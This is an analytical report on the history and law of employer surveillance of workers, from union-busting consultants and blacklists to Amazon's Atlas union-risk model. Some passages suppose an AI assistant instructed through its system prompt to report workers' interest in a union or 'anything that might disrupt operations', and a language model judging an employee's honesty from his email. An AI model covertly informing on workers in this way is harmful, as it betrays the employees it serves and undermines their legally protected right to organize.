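Employers still wanted help against unions after the detective agencies stopped providing it. In 1939, two years after Pinkerton's vote, Nathan Shefferman founded a consulting firm in Chicago called Labor Relations Associates, with backing from the retailer Sears, Roebuck. It had several hundred clients by 1957, when a Senate committee under John McClellan of Arkansas investigated it. The firm organized groups of employees to campaign against unions and used attitude surveys to identify workers likely to join one. The committee also heard evidence of spying.

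A survey presented as a way to improve morale but used to identify union supporters is covert surveillance because it hides its purpose. It is also cheaper than an informer, since the workers fill it in themselves. Consultants could also have supervisors watch the workers. Supervisors were already on the payroll, and since 1947 they have had no right to organize under the act, so a company can fire one who refuses to help fight a union. Companies therefore had less need to recruit workers in debt as informers for $40 a month.

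Shefferman's career shows that covert work continued under a different name. How much of the earlier spying continued this way is unknown, because nobody counted informers in the 1950s as La Follette's staff had in the 1930s. Paid spies who became secretaries of their union locals seem to have become rarer. Consultants took over the job of telling management who supported the union, and mostly got the information by other means.

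Congress responded in 1959 with the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act. The act tried to make exposure routine by requiring both the consultants and the employers who hired them to file public reports with the Department of Labor, but it did not ban the consultants' work.

| Form | Who files it | What it covers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | Employer | Spending to interfere with organizing or to get information on workers or a union in a labor dispute; deals with consultants to do such work or persuade workers | Within 90 days of the end of its financial year |
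| LM-20 | Consultant | The terms of an agreement to persuade workers or supply such information | Within 30 days of the agreement |
| LM-21 | Consultant | The year's receipts and payments | Within 90 days of the end of its financial year |

Abruzzo explains that the department expects employers to report what they spend on surveillance technology and the time spent installing it, operating it and analyzing what it produces. Willfully failing to file is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

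The exemption for advice leaves a large gap. A consultant who only advises an employer does not have to report, and for most of the law's history the department has applied this to consultants who write speeches and train supervisors but never speak to workers directly. In 2016 the department tried to narrow the exemption so that these consultants would have to report. A federal judge in Texas blocked the new rule before it took effect, and the department withdrew it in 2018. Supplying information about workers goes beyond advice, so the exemption should not cover it. But a consultant who teaches supervisors how to recognize a union supporter, and leaves them to inform the employer, can plausibly call that advice.

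Compliance looks poor, though the evidence is thin. Martin Jay Levitt, a consultant who turned against the trade, wrote in a 1993 memoir that he had never filed a report and that few of his colleagues did. This is one person's account, and he had a financial interest in selling the book. The department's enforcement gives a better reason to doubt compliance. According to Abruzzo, the department relies on findings by the labor board. In effect, the law works mainly after someone else has uncovered the surveillance it was meant to reveal. A case that the employer settles produces no finding, so Abruzzo told her regional offices to put a promise to file into settlements.

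Cheap AI would weaken the reporting duty further. When Chrysler got John Andrews's reports through a detective agency, there was at least a bill to report. An employer that adds one sentence to the system prompt of an assistant it already pays for may never receive a separate bill. The duty would still formally apply, but the amount to report might be only a few dollars of computing and an hour of somebody's time.

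### The 2022 memo and its withdrawal

Abruzzo wrote her October 2022 memo on electronic monitoring because she thought the existing rules, which deal mainly with employers who are looking for union activity, left too much out. She was also worried about monitoring so constant that workers could not talk about a union without their employer finding out, even if the employer wasn't trying to. She noted that the board has long recognized a right to keep union activity confidential.

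Her proposal had several steps:

1. The general counsel shows that the employer's monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from protected organizing. The board then presumes that they are unlawful.
2. The employer can answer that the practices meet a legitimate business need, and that nothing less harmful to workers' rights would meet it.
3. If it succeeds, the board weighs that need against the employees' rights.
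4. If the need weighs more, the employer may continue, but must tell employees what technology it uses, why, and what it does with the information, unless special circumstances require secrecy.

The last step would have mattered most for covert surveillance, because even an employer with a good reason to monitor would normally have had to disclose the monitoring.

A general counsel can only propose such a test, and the board never adopted it. An NLRB judge, ruling on a general counsel's challenge to a company's camera system, noted that no board decision had held that merely having such a system interferes with workers' rights. In another case, a produce company's driver covered the camera in his truck during a lunch break, and a supervisor messaged him that this was against company rules. The board thought the message created an impression of surveillance, but in 2024 a federal appeals court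 disagreed. Barnes & Thornburg's *NLRB's Recent Move to Reduce Employers' Ability to Monitor Employee Productivity* presents this as the defeat of an attempt to prohibit video monitoring. The dispute was narrower than that, since it concerned one text message, but the law firm is right that most successful cases involve an employer that was looking for union activity.

The NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* records that Abruzzo's successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo on February 14, 2025. He withdrew at least 17 others at the same time. He cited a growing backlog of cases, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins quotes him as writing that "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing." The withdrawal ended the effort to extend the law on spying, along with the instruction to put reporting promises into settlements. The law itself did not change, because it rests on board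 and court decisions.

Nobody has revived the proposal. In August 2026, Carey published a list of precedents she wants the board to overturn. It includes *Stericycle* (2023) but not the rules against surveillance or creating the impression of it. Under *Stericycle*, a workplace rule that could reasonably discourage organizing is presumptively unlawful unless the employer proves that it serves a legitimate business interest that a narrower rule would not serve. Abruzzo had described her monitoring test as consistent with the approach she was urging in that case. If the board overturns *Stericycle*, a future general counsel who wanted to try Abruzzo's test again would have less precedent to support it.

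The board may well agree with Carey. Republicans have held a 3–1 majority since August 2026 and will keep it until at least December 2027, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports the enlarged majority's first reversal of a precedent, on discipline for outbursts during protected activity. In October the board upheld a Tesla rule restricting the use of company technology at a New York plant where workers were organizing, as Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* reports. Such a rule can give an employer a reason to check how people use its systems, though the case was not about surveillance.

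Enforcement also depends on staff. *Trump's NLRB Doesn't Want to Investigate Worker Complaints* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the agency has too few people to do its job and has made complaints harder to submit. Carey disputes this, writing that her staff have finished investigating 9,247 of the cases that were waiting when she arrived, cutting that backlog by more than half. Her figure measures speed, not how many of those workers received a remedy. *NLRB Legal Chief Calls for Lighter Policing of Workplace Rules* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that she has also told regional offices to concentrate on obviously unlawful workplace rules, because many pending cases had no evidence that the employer had enforced the rule or that it had harmed anyone.

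### How the board would weigh a reason for AI monitoring

Employers usually have a respectable reason for monitoring, and safety is one of the most common. *Labor Organizing and AI Surveillance in the Workplace* (Scott, 2024) describes companies that advertise AI cameras for factories as a way to spot injured workers. The same cameras also record who stops to talk to whom, which is how most organizing starts. Scott worries that safety can become a pretext for wider monitoring.

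Suppose a warehouse company installs such cameras and the software logs every conversation that lasts longer than two minutes. Under existing law, the board would look at why the company installed the system and how it used it. If the company bought the cameras because it had heard about a union drive, it broke the law, even if the cameras also detect injuries. It also broke the law if a manager later searched the log for organizers. When an employer films workers who are openly picketing or handing out leaflets, the board weighs the employer's justification against the tendency of filming to intimidate them. Evidence of a specific danger, such as earlier violence at the gate, would count for much more than a general wish to keep records. But if the company never uses the system to target union activity, the workers probably have no case under existing law, however much the cameras discourage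 them from talking.

Abruzzo's test would have made the company justify the log. Detecting a fall does not require a record of conversations, so the company would probably have lost on that point before anyone weighed its needs against workers' rights. It could have kept the cameras by turning off the log, excluding the break room and telling workers what the system does. Employers can fairly object that the test would treat many ordinary cameras as suspect and make judges second-guess safety decisions. The test's advantage is that nobody would have to prove what a manager was thinking.

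That advantage is greatest with a general-purpose assistant. An employer that uses the system prompt to make the assistant report interest in a union is breaking existing law, and the prompt is better evidence than most of what La Follette's staff found in the waste paper. Someone would still have to suspect the instruction, file a charge and obtain the prompt before the employer changed it. A more careful employer could tell the assistant to report "anything that might disrupt operations or affect staffing". This doesn't mention unions, and a manager could defend it as ordinary planning, but a model that follows it may well report a union meeting. The general counsel would then have to prove that the employer wanted those reports, or at least kept using them after seeing what they contained.

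## How did employers investigate private lives and keep blacklists, and which laws stopped them?

US labor law protects workers who organize, but it does little to stop employers from investigating whether a worker drinks, owes money or is ill. It also doesn't apply in other countries, where employers have shared blacklists. Legislators in several countries eventually restricted such investigations and blacklists, but long after Ford Motor Company began inspecting its workers' homes.

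### Ford's home visits

In January 1914 Ford announced it would pay workers five dollars a day, about twice what they had been earning. Much of this was a share of the profits, which Ford reserved for workers it considered "worthy", according to a text quoted in Legally Sociable's *The sociological department at Ford* (2012). Ford set up a Sociological Department, later led by the Reverend Samuel Marquis, to find out who was worthy.

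The department's investigators visited homes unannounced and took notes on how clean and safe they were. They also checked bank deposits, children's school attendance and divorce filings, according to The Henry Ford's *Checking on Ford Employees Home Conditions*, a catalogue entry from an independent museum that Henry Ford founded. A worker had to be thrifty and continent, keep his home neat and his children healthy, and be married if he was under 22, according to a book by the historian Richard Snow quoted in Jalopnik's *When Henry Ford's Benevolent Secret Police Ruled His Workers*. The department also taught English and gave legal advice, so some families probably benefited from the visits.

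Ford used the results to compile statistics as well as to decide pay. A January 1917 table, described in The Henry Ford's *Document Noting Living Conditions of Ford Motor Company Employees, According to Nationality*, rates workers' homes as good, fair or poor for each nationality. In *Fordist Applied Research in the Era of the Five-Dollar Day*, Loizides and Sonnad treat the department's data collection in early 1914 as an early attempt at applied social research.

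The original team had 50 investigators, according to Jalopnik, a car website, so estimates based on that number are rough. Ford had about 13,000 workers at the time, or 260 per investigator. At five homes a day, each investigator could have visited all 260 in about two months. If Ford also paid the investigators five dollars a day, the team cost about $78,000 a year, or $6 per worker. General Motors later spent about $2.20 per worker on detectives and got roughly one informer per thousand people. Ford's investigators covered far more people because they did not have to win anyone's trust, since a worker who refused to let them in risked losing half his pay.

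Most of this surveillance was open, in that workers knew why the investigator was at the door, though perhaps not whom else he had asked about them. No law stopped the scheme. This phase of the department's work ended when Ford reorganized in 1920. Prices had roughly doubled since 1914, so by then the five dollars gave the company much less power over how people lived. The practice may have outlasted the pay scheme, since the museum also holds a *Manual of Procedures, Sociological Section, Ford Motor Company, circa 1946* with a form for home visits. By the 1930s, Ford was known for its network of company spies.

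### The lie-detector ban

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner then judges whether the answers were honest. American employers used it to screen applicants and question staff. PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes employment law, cites an estimate of 2 million workplace tests a year before Congress acted. That would be about one test a year for every 45 private-sector jobs. The site does not show how the estimate was made, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

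President Reagan signed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act on June 27, 1988, and it took effect six months later, according to the US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet 36* (2008). Most private employers may no longer require or even request a lie-detector test, and they may not punish anyone for refusing one. The act has several exemptions:

- Federal, state and local governments may still test their own employees.
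- The federal government may test some private individuals who do national security work.
- Security firms may test applicants for certain guard jobs, and drug manufacturers and distributors may test applicants who would have access to controlled drugs.
- Any employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph test during an investigation of a specific loss, such as a theft, if it reasonably suspects that employee.

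Examiners who give the tests that remain legal need a license and either a bond or liability insurance, and they may disclose the results only to a few parties. The act set the maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation, and the US Department of Labor has had to adjust it for inflation every year since 2016.

PolicyRisk concludes that the act effectively ended routine testing in private companies. It gives no count of later tests, but the conclusion is plausible because the ban is easy to enforce. People notice when they are given a polygraph test, so every illegal test has a witness with a reason to complain. The Labor Department only has to show that the employer asked for the test, while the labor board often has to prove what an employer was thinking when a manager watched union activity. Employers also had little reason to fight for an unreliable test when they had other ways to screen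 people.

The same narrowness makes the ban easy to get around. Congress anticipated some of this and covered voice stress analyzers and any similar mechanical or electrical device used to give an opinion on a person's honesty. But the department's regulations exclude written honesty tests from the ban, even when a machine scores them, so an employer could stop using the polygraph and give applicants a questionnaire about stealing instead.

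Suppose a company has a language model read an employee's email from the past year and report whether he is hiding something. A court might call the model a similar device, or it might decide that judging someone's writing is closer to scoring a written test. If the model reports only that the employee seems to be looking for another job, the report contains no opinion on his honesty, and the act almost certainly does not apply.

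### The British construction blacklist

Construction workers move from site to site, so a building company can get rid of a union activist by not hiring him for the next job. Large British contractors shared a blacklist for this purpose for decades. The best account of how it worked is the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013), a report by members of Parliament who questioned the man who ran the blacklist.

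The list began with the Economic League, founded in 1919 to fight what its members regarded as subversion. After a national building strike in the early 1970s, the League's construction members paid extra for a service that collected information on potentially disruptive workers. The League closed in 1993 after the press and Parliament scrutinized it. The construction companies then set up the Consulting Association and put Ian Kerr, who had worked for the League since 1969, in charge of it.

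Sir Robert McAlpine, one of the biggest contractors, lent the new association £10,000 to buy the old construction files and gave it another £10,000 to get started. It also paid £10,000 to two former League officials, essentially to stay away from Kerr. The committee never understood why the companies had to buy files they had largely supplied themselves.

A company about to hire faxed its list of applicants to Kerr's office. Kerr checked the names against a card index and telephoned the personnel clerk. Usually he said "All clear", but if he had a card on someone, he said "All clear, except" and gave the name. He then read the card to the company's main contact, normally at the level of a personnel director, who decided what to do. The clerk never learned what was on the card, and the office destroyed the faxed lists at the end of each day.

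The cards, about 3,200 in all, recorded people's trades, union activities and personal relationships, often with a National Insurance number to help identify them. Companies supplied much of the information, and Kerr added to it by subscribing to left-wing papers and searching radical bookshops. The committee found that many entries were "little more than gossip" and that companies had sometimes blacklisted whole groups of workers at once. Kerr told the committee that he passed on the cards without comment and that a card did not automatically deprive anyone of a job, an argument the committee called "evasive wordplay".

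### The price of a name check

Kerr charged between £1.00 and £2.20 per name over the years, on top of an annual subscription. The committee gives the initial subscription as £3,500, while The Register's *Builder blacklist boss hit with £5,000 fine* (2009) gives £3,000, perhaps because the fee changed. Forty-three companies or divisions subscribed at some point.

| Who paid | Period | Amount | What it comes to |
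|---|---|---|---|
| All subscribers | April 2006 to February 2009 | £478,937 | About £164,000 a year, or £51 per person on file |
| Skanska and its predecessors | 1996/97 to 2008/09 | Over £200,000 | About £3 per check, subscription included |
| Sir Robert McAlpine | 1996/97 to 2008/09 | Over £150,000 | About £11,500 a year |

The Skanska price depends on the company's own estimate, extrapolated from invoices, that it made around 66,000 checks. Skanska's personnel chief said that more than 90,000 people worked on its sites in 2008 alone. Still, 66,000 checks means that the company checked names routinely, without waiting for a reason to suspect anyone.

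An informer like John Andrews cost about $56,000 a year in today's money, so a £3 check was very cheap by comparison. The companies kept the price low by pooling what their site managers already knew and having one small office link it for all of them. The index mainly made old information easier to act on, so a man who complained about safety on one site could be refused work on dozens of others. Unlike an informer, it gave managers no information about what workers on their sites were planning that week.

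### The raid and the fine

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the association from an article in *The Guardian* in June 2008. It traced the association's office to Droitwich, got a search warrant and raided it in February 2009. The warrant covered only a blacklist of construction workers, so the investigators took the card index and left behind 90% to 95% of the papers. Kerr also had files on environmental activists, which did not survive.

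The ICO prosecuted Kerr for failing to register as a holder of personal data, which was close to the only offence available. *Construction blacklister to be sentenced at crown court* (Gilbert, 2009) reported that magistrates thought their maximum fine of £5,000 was "wholly inadequate" and sent the case to a higher court, which could impose an unlimited fine. The higher court fined Kerr £5,000, or £1.56 for each person on file, which was less than he charged to check a name. McAlpine paid the fine.

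The ICO did not prosecute any of the companies. It sent 14 of them enforcement notices ordering them to stop using the data, and ignoring a notice would have been a crime. Its deputy head told the committee that seizing the index had closed down the practice.

British data protection law already let people ask an organization for the information it held on them, but a worker could not ask the Consulting Association for his card if he did not know the association existed. After the raid, the ICO invited people to get in touch, and 2,400 called. It matched 198 of them to a card, only 6% of the people on file. Many of the others on file may never have suspected anything, or may have blamed the economy for their trouble finding work. At first the ICO did not write to people because many addresses were old, but it later searched for them with the help of unions, a credit agency and the government's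 pensions department.

### The 2010 regulations

The government could have banned the blacklist years earlier. A 1999 law gave ministers the power to outlaw blacklists of trade unionists, and in 2003 they published draft rules. According to the UK Government's *The Blacklisting of Trade Unionists* (2009), they shelved the rules because the evidence suggested that blacklisting had died out in the early 1990s. The Consulting Association had been running for ten years by then, and none of its subscribers corrected the mistake. Even after the raid, the main employers' organization opposed the rules, arguing that only one case had come to light. Unions replied that evidence of a secret practice is hard to find.

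The rules came into force in 2010. Under *The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* (2010), nobody may compile, use, sell or supply a prohibited list. A list is prohibited if it meets two conditions:

1. It contains details of people who are or have been union members, or who take part or have taken part in union activities.
2. Someone compiled it with a view to employers or employment agencies using it to discriminate against such people.

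A worker who loses a job or suffers other harm because of such a list can complain to an employment tribunal. The government made some allowance for the secrecy of these lists. Once the worker has shown enough to suggest that the employer used a blacklist, the employer has to prove that it did not. The tribunal can also extend the normal three-month deadline if that seems fair. A worker who wins normally receives at least £5,000.

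But the government refused to make blacklisting a crime or to give any public body the job of investigating it. It argued that criminal offences are unusual in employment law and that the ICO already had powers to investigate. So the worker still has to find out about the list before anyone else will do much about it.

The second condition also leaves a gap. Lawyers pointed out during the consultation that someone might draw up a list for a harmless reason and later use it to discriminate. They proposed adding the words "or is used" to the definition. The government replied that the 1999 law did not give it the power to do that, and that blacklisters would normally rework such data into a new list anyway. It promised to reconsider if this became a problem.

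To close this gap, the Employment Rights Act 2025 extends the protection to lists that are used to discriminate even if nobody prepared them for that purpose, and to lists created by predictive technology, according to Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections*. The government expects the changes to take effect in 2027. MyLawyer's *Trade union blacklists* gives the example of a list that AI compiles for another purpose and that a company later buys to discriminate.

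The new rules may still apply only where there is a list. In 2009 the government accepted that a record of one person would probably fall outside the regulations, though it thought a tribunal would treat a collection of such records as one list. Kerr needed his cards because he could not research each applicant from scratch for £2.20. An AI agent that looks up one applicant, reports on him and stores nothing might not create a list. Refusing someone a job for belonging to a union would still be illegal, but the applicant would have to prove that this was the reason.

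### What the companies eventually paid

The 2010 regulations were not retrospective, so they did not help the people on Kerr's cards. Some workers had already taken claims to tribunals. Carillion accepted that one of them, Dave Smith, had been blacklisted, but he lost because he had worked for a subcontractor and Carillion was not legally his employer.

Several hundred workers sued in the High Court instead. In 2014 eight of the companies launched their own compensation scheme, which the committee's final report called an "act of bad faith" (UK Parliament, *Unilateral blacklisting compensation scheme an "act of bad faith"*, 2015). The companies made limited admissions of liability in October 2015 and settled the following spring, shortly before the trial. On May 11, 2016, they apologized in open court and acknowledged that people had lost work because of the list, as the claimants' lawyers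 report in Leigh Day's *Blacklisted workers win compensation and apology from construction companies* (2016).

GMB (2016), one of the unions, put the total at around £75 million for 771 claimants, including the legal costs of both sides. Hazards (2016), a workplace safety magazine, gives amounts for each group:

| Group | Claimants | Compensation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unite | 256 | £10.4 million | £41,000 |
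| UCATT | 156 | £8.9 million | £57,000 |
| GMB | 116 | £5.4 million | £47,000 |
| Clients of Guney, Clark and Ryan | 167 | £6.6 million | £40,000 |

These add up to £31.3 million for 695 people. With the £25 million that Hazards estimates for legal fees, the total is about £56 million, well short of GMB's £75 million. Earlier settlements may account for some of the difference, but GMB's figure is best treated as a union estimate. The average of about £45,000 per claimant is more reliable.

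Even £56 million is more than 20 times what the association would have collected in 16 years at its final rate. The companies paid because of private lawsuits, which were possible because the ICO had seized the cards. But the 771 claimants were less than a quarter of the people on file, and they settled seven years after the raid.

### IKEA France and the police files

IKEA's French subsidiary paid outsiders to investigate its staff and job applicants. One of them, a security firm called Eirpace, used its contacts to get information from a police-only database of recorded offences, Delano reports. Prosecutors also accused the company of reviewing employees' bank records and sometimes using fake employees to write reports on staff, according to *IKEA fined $1.2 million for spying on French employees* (Pailliez, 2021). Labor spies did much the same job in the 1930s. The company investigated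 about 400 people, according to *Ikea France fined €1m over staff surveillance scandal*, in the trade publication Decision Marketing.

The scheme became public in 2012, when the weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* published emails between managers and private investigators (Snoeck, 2021, *Ikea fined one million for spying on staff*). The union Force Ouvrière took legal action, and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation the same year. The trial began in March 2021.

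In June 2021 a court in Versailles found that IKEA France had used illegal surveillance between 2009 and 2012 to identify troublemakers and profile customers in dispute with it, Euronews (2021) reported. The court fined the company €1 million. Jean-Louis Baillot, a former chief executive, received a two-year suspended sentence and a €50,000 fine for "receiving personal data by fraudulent means", according to The Jakarta Post's *Ikea France found guilty in employee spying scandal* (2021). Jean-François Paris, the former head of risk, received an 18-month suspended sentence, and the court acquitted some of the other defendants. Baillot had denied wrongdoing, and the company's lawyers denied a strategy of "generalised espionage". IKEA's parent company apologized and said it had taken steps to prevent it from happening again.

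The fine works out at €2,500 per person investigated, which a company of IKEA's size could easily afford. With damages, the company had to pay about €1.1 million, according to WSLS's *Ikea fined $1.3 million over spying campaign in France* (2021), so the victims can have received only a few hundred euros each on average. The criminal convictions may have been the greater deterrent, because a company can budget for a fine but few managers would accept a criminal record to get a better background check. However, the case took nine years and nobody went to prison, which weakened the deterrent.

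IKEA also made the prosecutors' work easier by using police records. Employers have no legitimate access to police databases, so prosecutors did not have to argue about how much vetting is reasonable. If the company had learned the same facts from social media, the criminal case would probably have been much harder to make.

### H&M's notes on its employees

The clothing retailer H&M collected private information about employees at its service center in Nuremberg, Germany, by talking with them. Team leaders held "Welcome Back Talks" with employees who returned from vacation or sick leave, and often wrote down what they had done on vacation or what symptoms and diagnoses they had. Some team leaders also learned about family problems and religious beliefs from casual conversations. The company stored the notes on a network drive, where up to 50 managers could read some of them. It used the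 notes to build profiles for employment decisions.

H&M supervisors had been keeping files on employees since at least 2014, according to *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020), a regulator's account republished by the EDPB, the board that coordinates European data protection authorities. Employees knew about the friendly chats that this began with, but the surveillance was covert because the company hid the existence of the files.

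In October 2019 a configuration error made the notes visible to everyone in the company for several hours. The press reported it, and the data protection commissioner in Hamburg, where the H&M subsidiary is registered, ordered the company to freeze the drive and hand it over. The company supplied about 60 gigabytes of data, and witnesses confirmed the practice.

A year later the commissioner fined H&M €35,258,707.95 under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since May 2018. For serious violations, a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (K&L Gates, *Hamburg Data Protection Supervisory Authority Issues Record Breaking 35 Million Fine*, 2020). H&M also apologized, compensated the employees, appointed a data protection coordinator and promised better protection for whistleblowers.

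The commissioner thought the fine was high enough to deter other companies. It was about 35 times what IKEA France paid in a case that affected a similar number of people. But the H&M group's sales in 2019 were roughly €22 billion, so the fine equaled about 14 hours of sales, and the maximum would have been around €880 million. H&M's cooperation probably lowered the fine. A large company might still accept a fine of this size, but the possible maximum would be hard to ignore.

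### How the legal tools compare

These laws differ mainly in what someone has to find out before they can be used.

| Legal tool | Example | What has to come out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a method | US polygraph law | The employer asked for a test | Employers can switch methods |
| Ban on a use | UK blacklist regulations | A list exists and its purpose was to discriminate | Purpose is hard to prove, and the worker has to bring the case |
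| Access to one's own file | UK and EU data protection law | Who holds the file | Useless against an organization nobody has heard of |
| Criminal liability | IKEA France | Particular people obtained data illegally | High standard of proof and long delays |
| Turnover-based fine | H&M | The company handled personal data unlawfully | The regulator has to learn of it |

Banning a method suits surveillance that workers can see, because legislators can write a clear rule and workers tend to notice and report violations. When software reads records the employer already has, a ban is a poor fit because workers may not notice anything. A ban on reading employee messages with AI would also cover spam filters and searches for leaked passwords, so legislators would have to add exceptions, and the rule would lose the simplicity that made the polygraph ban work.

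A ban on a use lasts longer because it applies whether the employer keeps its list on cards or in a neural network, but somebody has to prove the purpose. The British government tried to solve this by shifting the burden of proof to the employer, which seems like a good idea for any law against secret surveillance. It would have helped more if a public body could also search for violations.

The GDPR's rules apply to personal data in general, so the Hamburg commissioner did not need a specific law against writing down employees' illnesses after a chat. The GDPR also gives people the right to see their files, which is more useful against their own employer than it was against the Consulting Association, because they at least know whom to ask. An H&M employee could have requested her notes at any time after the GDPR took effect. But she would have needed some reason to think of asking, and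 an employer willing to keep secret files may not hand them all over.

### How the secrets came out

Ford's visits and the polygraph tests were never secret. The other three schemes were secret, and no regulator discovered any of them through a routine inspection. A newspaper article led the ICO to Kerr, someone leaked IKEA's emails to the press, and H&M accidentally exposed its own files.

Alan Wainwright, who had worked for several construction companies, complained to one of them, Haden Young, about its use of the Consulting Association. He told the committee that he then found himself on a blacklist and could not get work. Companies could therefore use the list to punish the people most likely to reveal it.

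We can use these cases to estimate, very roughly, the probability of exposure, which is the last part of the cost formula. The Consulting Association ran for 16 years before the raid, and H&M kept its notes for at least five before the error. The court found that IKEA's surveillance lasted about three years, but prosecutors believed it had begun nearly a decade earlier. If we count ten years for IKEA, the three schemes ran in secret for a total of 31 years before they were exposed, which gives about a 10% chance of exposure per year. The true figure is probably lower, perhaps much lower, because the sample leaves out schemes that were never exposed.

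In hindsight, the blacklist was not worth the financial risk if the chance of incurring the £75 million bill was 10% a year. Split equally among 44 companies, the bill would be about £1.7 million each, which makes the expected loss around £170,000 a year for each company, compared with the average of £11,500 that McAlpine was paying Kerr. But nobody could have expected such a bill in 1993, when blacklisting was legal, and a personnel director who did foresee it might reasonably have expected to retire first.

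The chance of exposure also depends on how many people know. If 50 managers can read a secret file, and each has a one in 500 chance per year of leaking it or exposing it by mistake, the chance that it comes out in a given year is about 9.5%. With only two readers, it is 0.4%. Kerr's association needed contacts in dozens of companies, and IKEA needed detectives with friends in the police. An employer that can do the same work with software and one trusted manager has far fewer people who could expose it.

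## What do employers do with monitoring software and AI today, and what limits them?

Amazon uses a model called Atlas to score its warehouses for the risk that workers there will organize. Outsiders learned how the model works in 2026 because of a labor dispute near Vancouver. Few current cases of an employer using AI to look for union activity are documented in as much detail, though most of the people who have written about this one sympathize with unions.

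### How the documents got out

Unifor, a Canadian private-sector union, began organizing in June 2023 at YVR2, an Amazon warehouse in Delta, British Columbia. In February 2024 Amazon sent in its Rapid Response Team, with managers from elsewhere in Canada and the United States. Drawing on the provincial labor board's first ruling in the case, *Amazon's Organizing Map* (Press, 2026) reports that the team talked to workers one at a time and phoned people who were off work, calling this a wellness check. Amazon said the team was there to deal with workplace concerns, but the board found that the union drive was one of the reasons for sending it.

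Unifor applied in May 2024 to represent the workers. Amazon then tried to dilute the union's support by hiring more people, and looked for extra goods to send through the warehouse to keep them busy. Two managers discussed 400,000 additional items, enough for fifty new hires. At $25 an hour, fifty full-time workers would cost about $2.6 million a year in wages, so Amazon was apparently willing to spend far more on acting against the union than it costs to read a message board.

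In July 2025 the British Columbia Labour Relations Board certified the union without a vote. The first panel had found a "lengthy and pervasive anti-union campaign" and "artificial hires", according to the board's later ruling, *Amazon Canada Fulfillment Services, ULC* (2026).

Unifor filed more complaints, and during the hearings it asked the board to consider four internal documents that Amazon had used partly to train managers. Amazon objected that they were irrelevant. *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity* (Sagan, 2026) reports that the board agreed in May 2026 because the original complaints had not been about training. But the documents had come up in public hearings and no order sealed them, as *How Amazon Busts Unions, In Its Own Words* (Fong, 2026) explains. Unifor was therefore free to give them to journalists, and their contents became public.

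Sagan reviewed the documents for The Logic, a Canadian business publication, before the labor advocates wrote about them. Fong and Rosenblum, who wrote *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (2026), are colleagues at the Center for Work and Democracy, and both got the material from Unifor. Their accounts agree with Sagan's on the main facts. Amazon disputes what Atlas is for but doesn't deny in its replies that Atlas exists.

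### What Atlas takes in

The documents call Atlas "a labour risk framework" and say that it uses hundreds of data points. Rosenblum gives the fullest list of them:

- Workers' comments on Voice of the Associate, Amazon's internal feedback board, and on outside forums such as Reddit, along with how many people upvoted or answered them.
- Workers' answers to questions that Amazon puts to them every day.
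- Training records, injuries, staff turnover and how long people have worked there.
- The local minimum wage and other economic conditions, the temperature inside and outside the building, and the distance to other workplaces with union activity.
- Anything managers notice that looks like organizing, such as workers signing union cards, calling in sick together or going to management as a group with demands. Each event gets a severity score.

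Amazon gets most of this information for very little money. It needs injury and turnover records anyway, and workers type their complaints into its systems. General Motors had to pay an informer to find out what people at a plant were angry about. According to Press, Amazon's spreadsheet recorded that workers at one New Jersey warehouse were angry about the noise and the music playlists.

Atlas combines these inputs into a "Labour Continuity Score" between 100 and 900, where a low score means a high risk of organizing. The company sorts its sites into five tiers, as Fong describes:

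| Tier | What Amazon expects | How a site gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organizing is under way or imminent | Workers are signing cards, or a union is running a campaign |
| 2 | The site will eventually reach Tier 1 | A forecast score between 200 and 300 |
| 3 | Labor activity is possible | A higher forecast score |
| 4 | Lower risk | A higher score still |
| 5 | No immediate risk | The highest scores |

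The documents, based on 2024 data, put 16 warehouses in Tier 1, including Delta. *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (Breese, 2026) reports that two others were in England, at Coventry and Sutton Coldfield. The spreadsheet entry for a Staten Island sorting center lists complaints about bathroom breaks, equipment and heat, records organizing by "internal activists", and marks the risk as rising. Rosenblum reports that the threat at four of the Tier 1 sites was rated high enough to justify sending the rapid response team.

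The American Prospect (2025) describes a 2020 Amazon memo about software called the geoSPatial Operating Console, or SPOC, which would map union activity across the company's sites.

### How well it predicts

The 16 Tier 1 sites are poor evidence that Atlas can predict unionization, although most news coverage has presented it as a tool for doing so. A site enters Tier 1 because organizing has already started there, and in several cases the organizing was public knowledge, so Amazon could have learned about it without a model. Workers in Pontiac, Michigan, went on strike in 2023, and workers at Rock Tavern, New York, held a practice picket on Cyber Monday that year.

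Tier 2 is a better test because sites were placed in it because of their forecasts. Its lowest-scoring site, at 223, was a warehouse in Riverside, California, where workers were complaining about how fast they had to stow and pick goods. The press has since reported three walkouts there, the latest in September 2026. That is an impressive hit, but nobody has published what happened at all the other Tier 2 sites, or how many walkouts there were at sites Atlas considered safe, so we can't calculate its precision or recall. Another Tier 2 site, in Bessemer, Alabama, had already held two union elections by then, so a manager who followed the news would have listed it without a forecast.

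Amazon acts on the scores, which makes their accuracy harder to check. If Atlas flags a warehouse and no union appears after Amazon replaces an unpopular supervisor and fixes the air conditioning, Amazon may have prevented one, or there may never have been any risk. To find out, Amazon would have to leave some flagged sites alone for comparison, and the accounts of the documents describe no such experiment.

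### Does Atlas watch individuals?

Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) reports that Amazon denies using Atlas to counter union activity. A spokesperson told Breese that Atlas covers "site/building level activity only" and that Amazon does not track individual workers' opinions, their union membership or any personal data. The company says it uses Atlas to see where workers need more support and to address the issues they raise.

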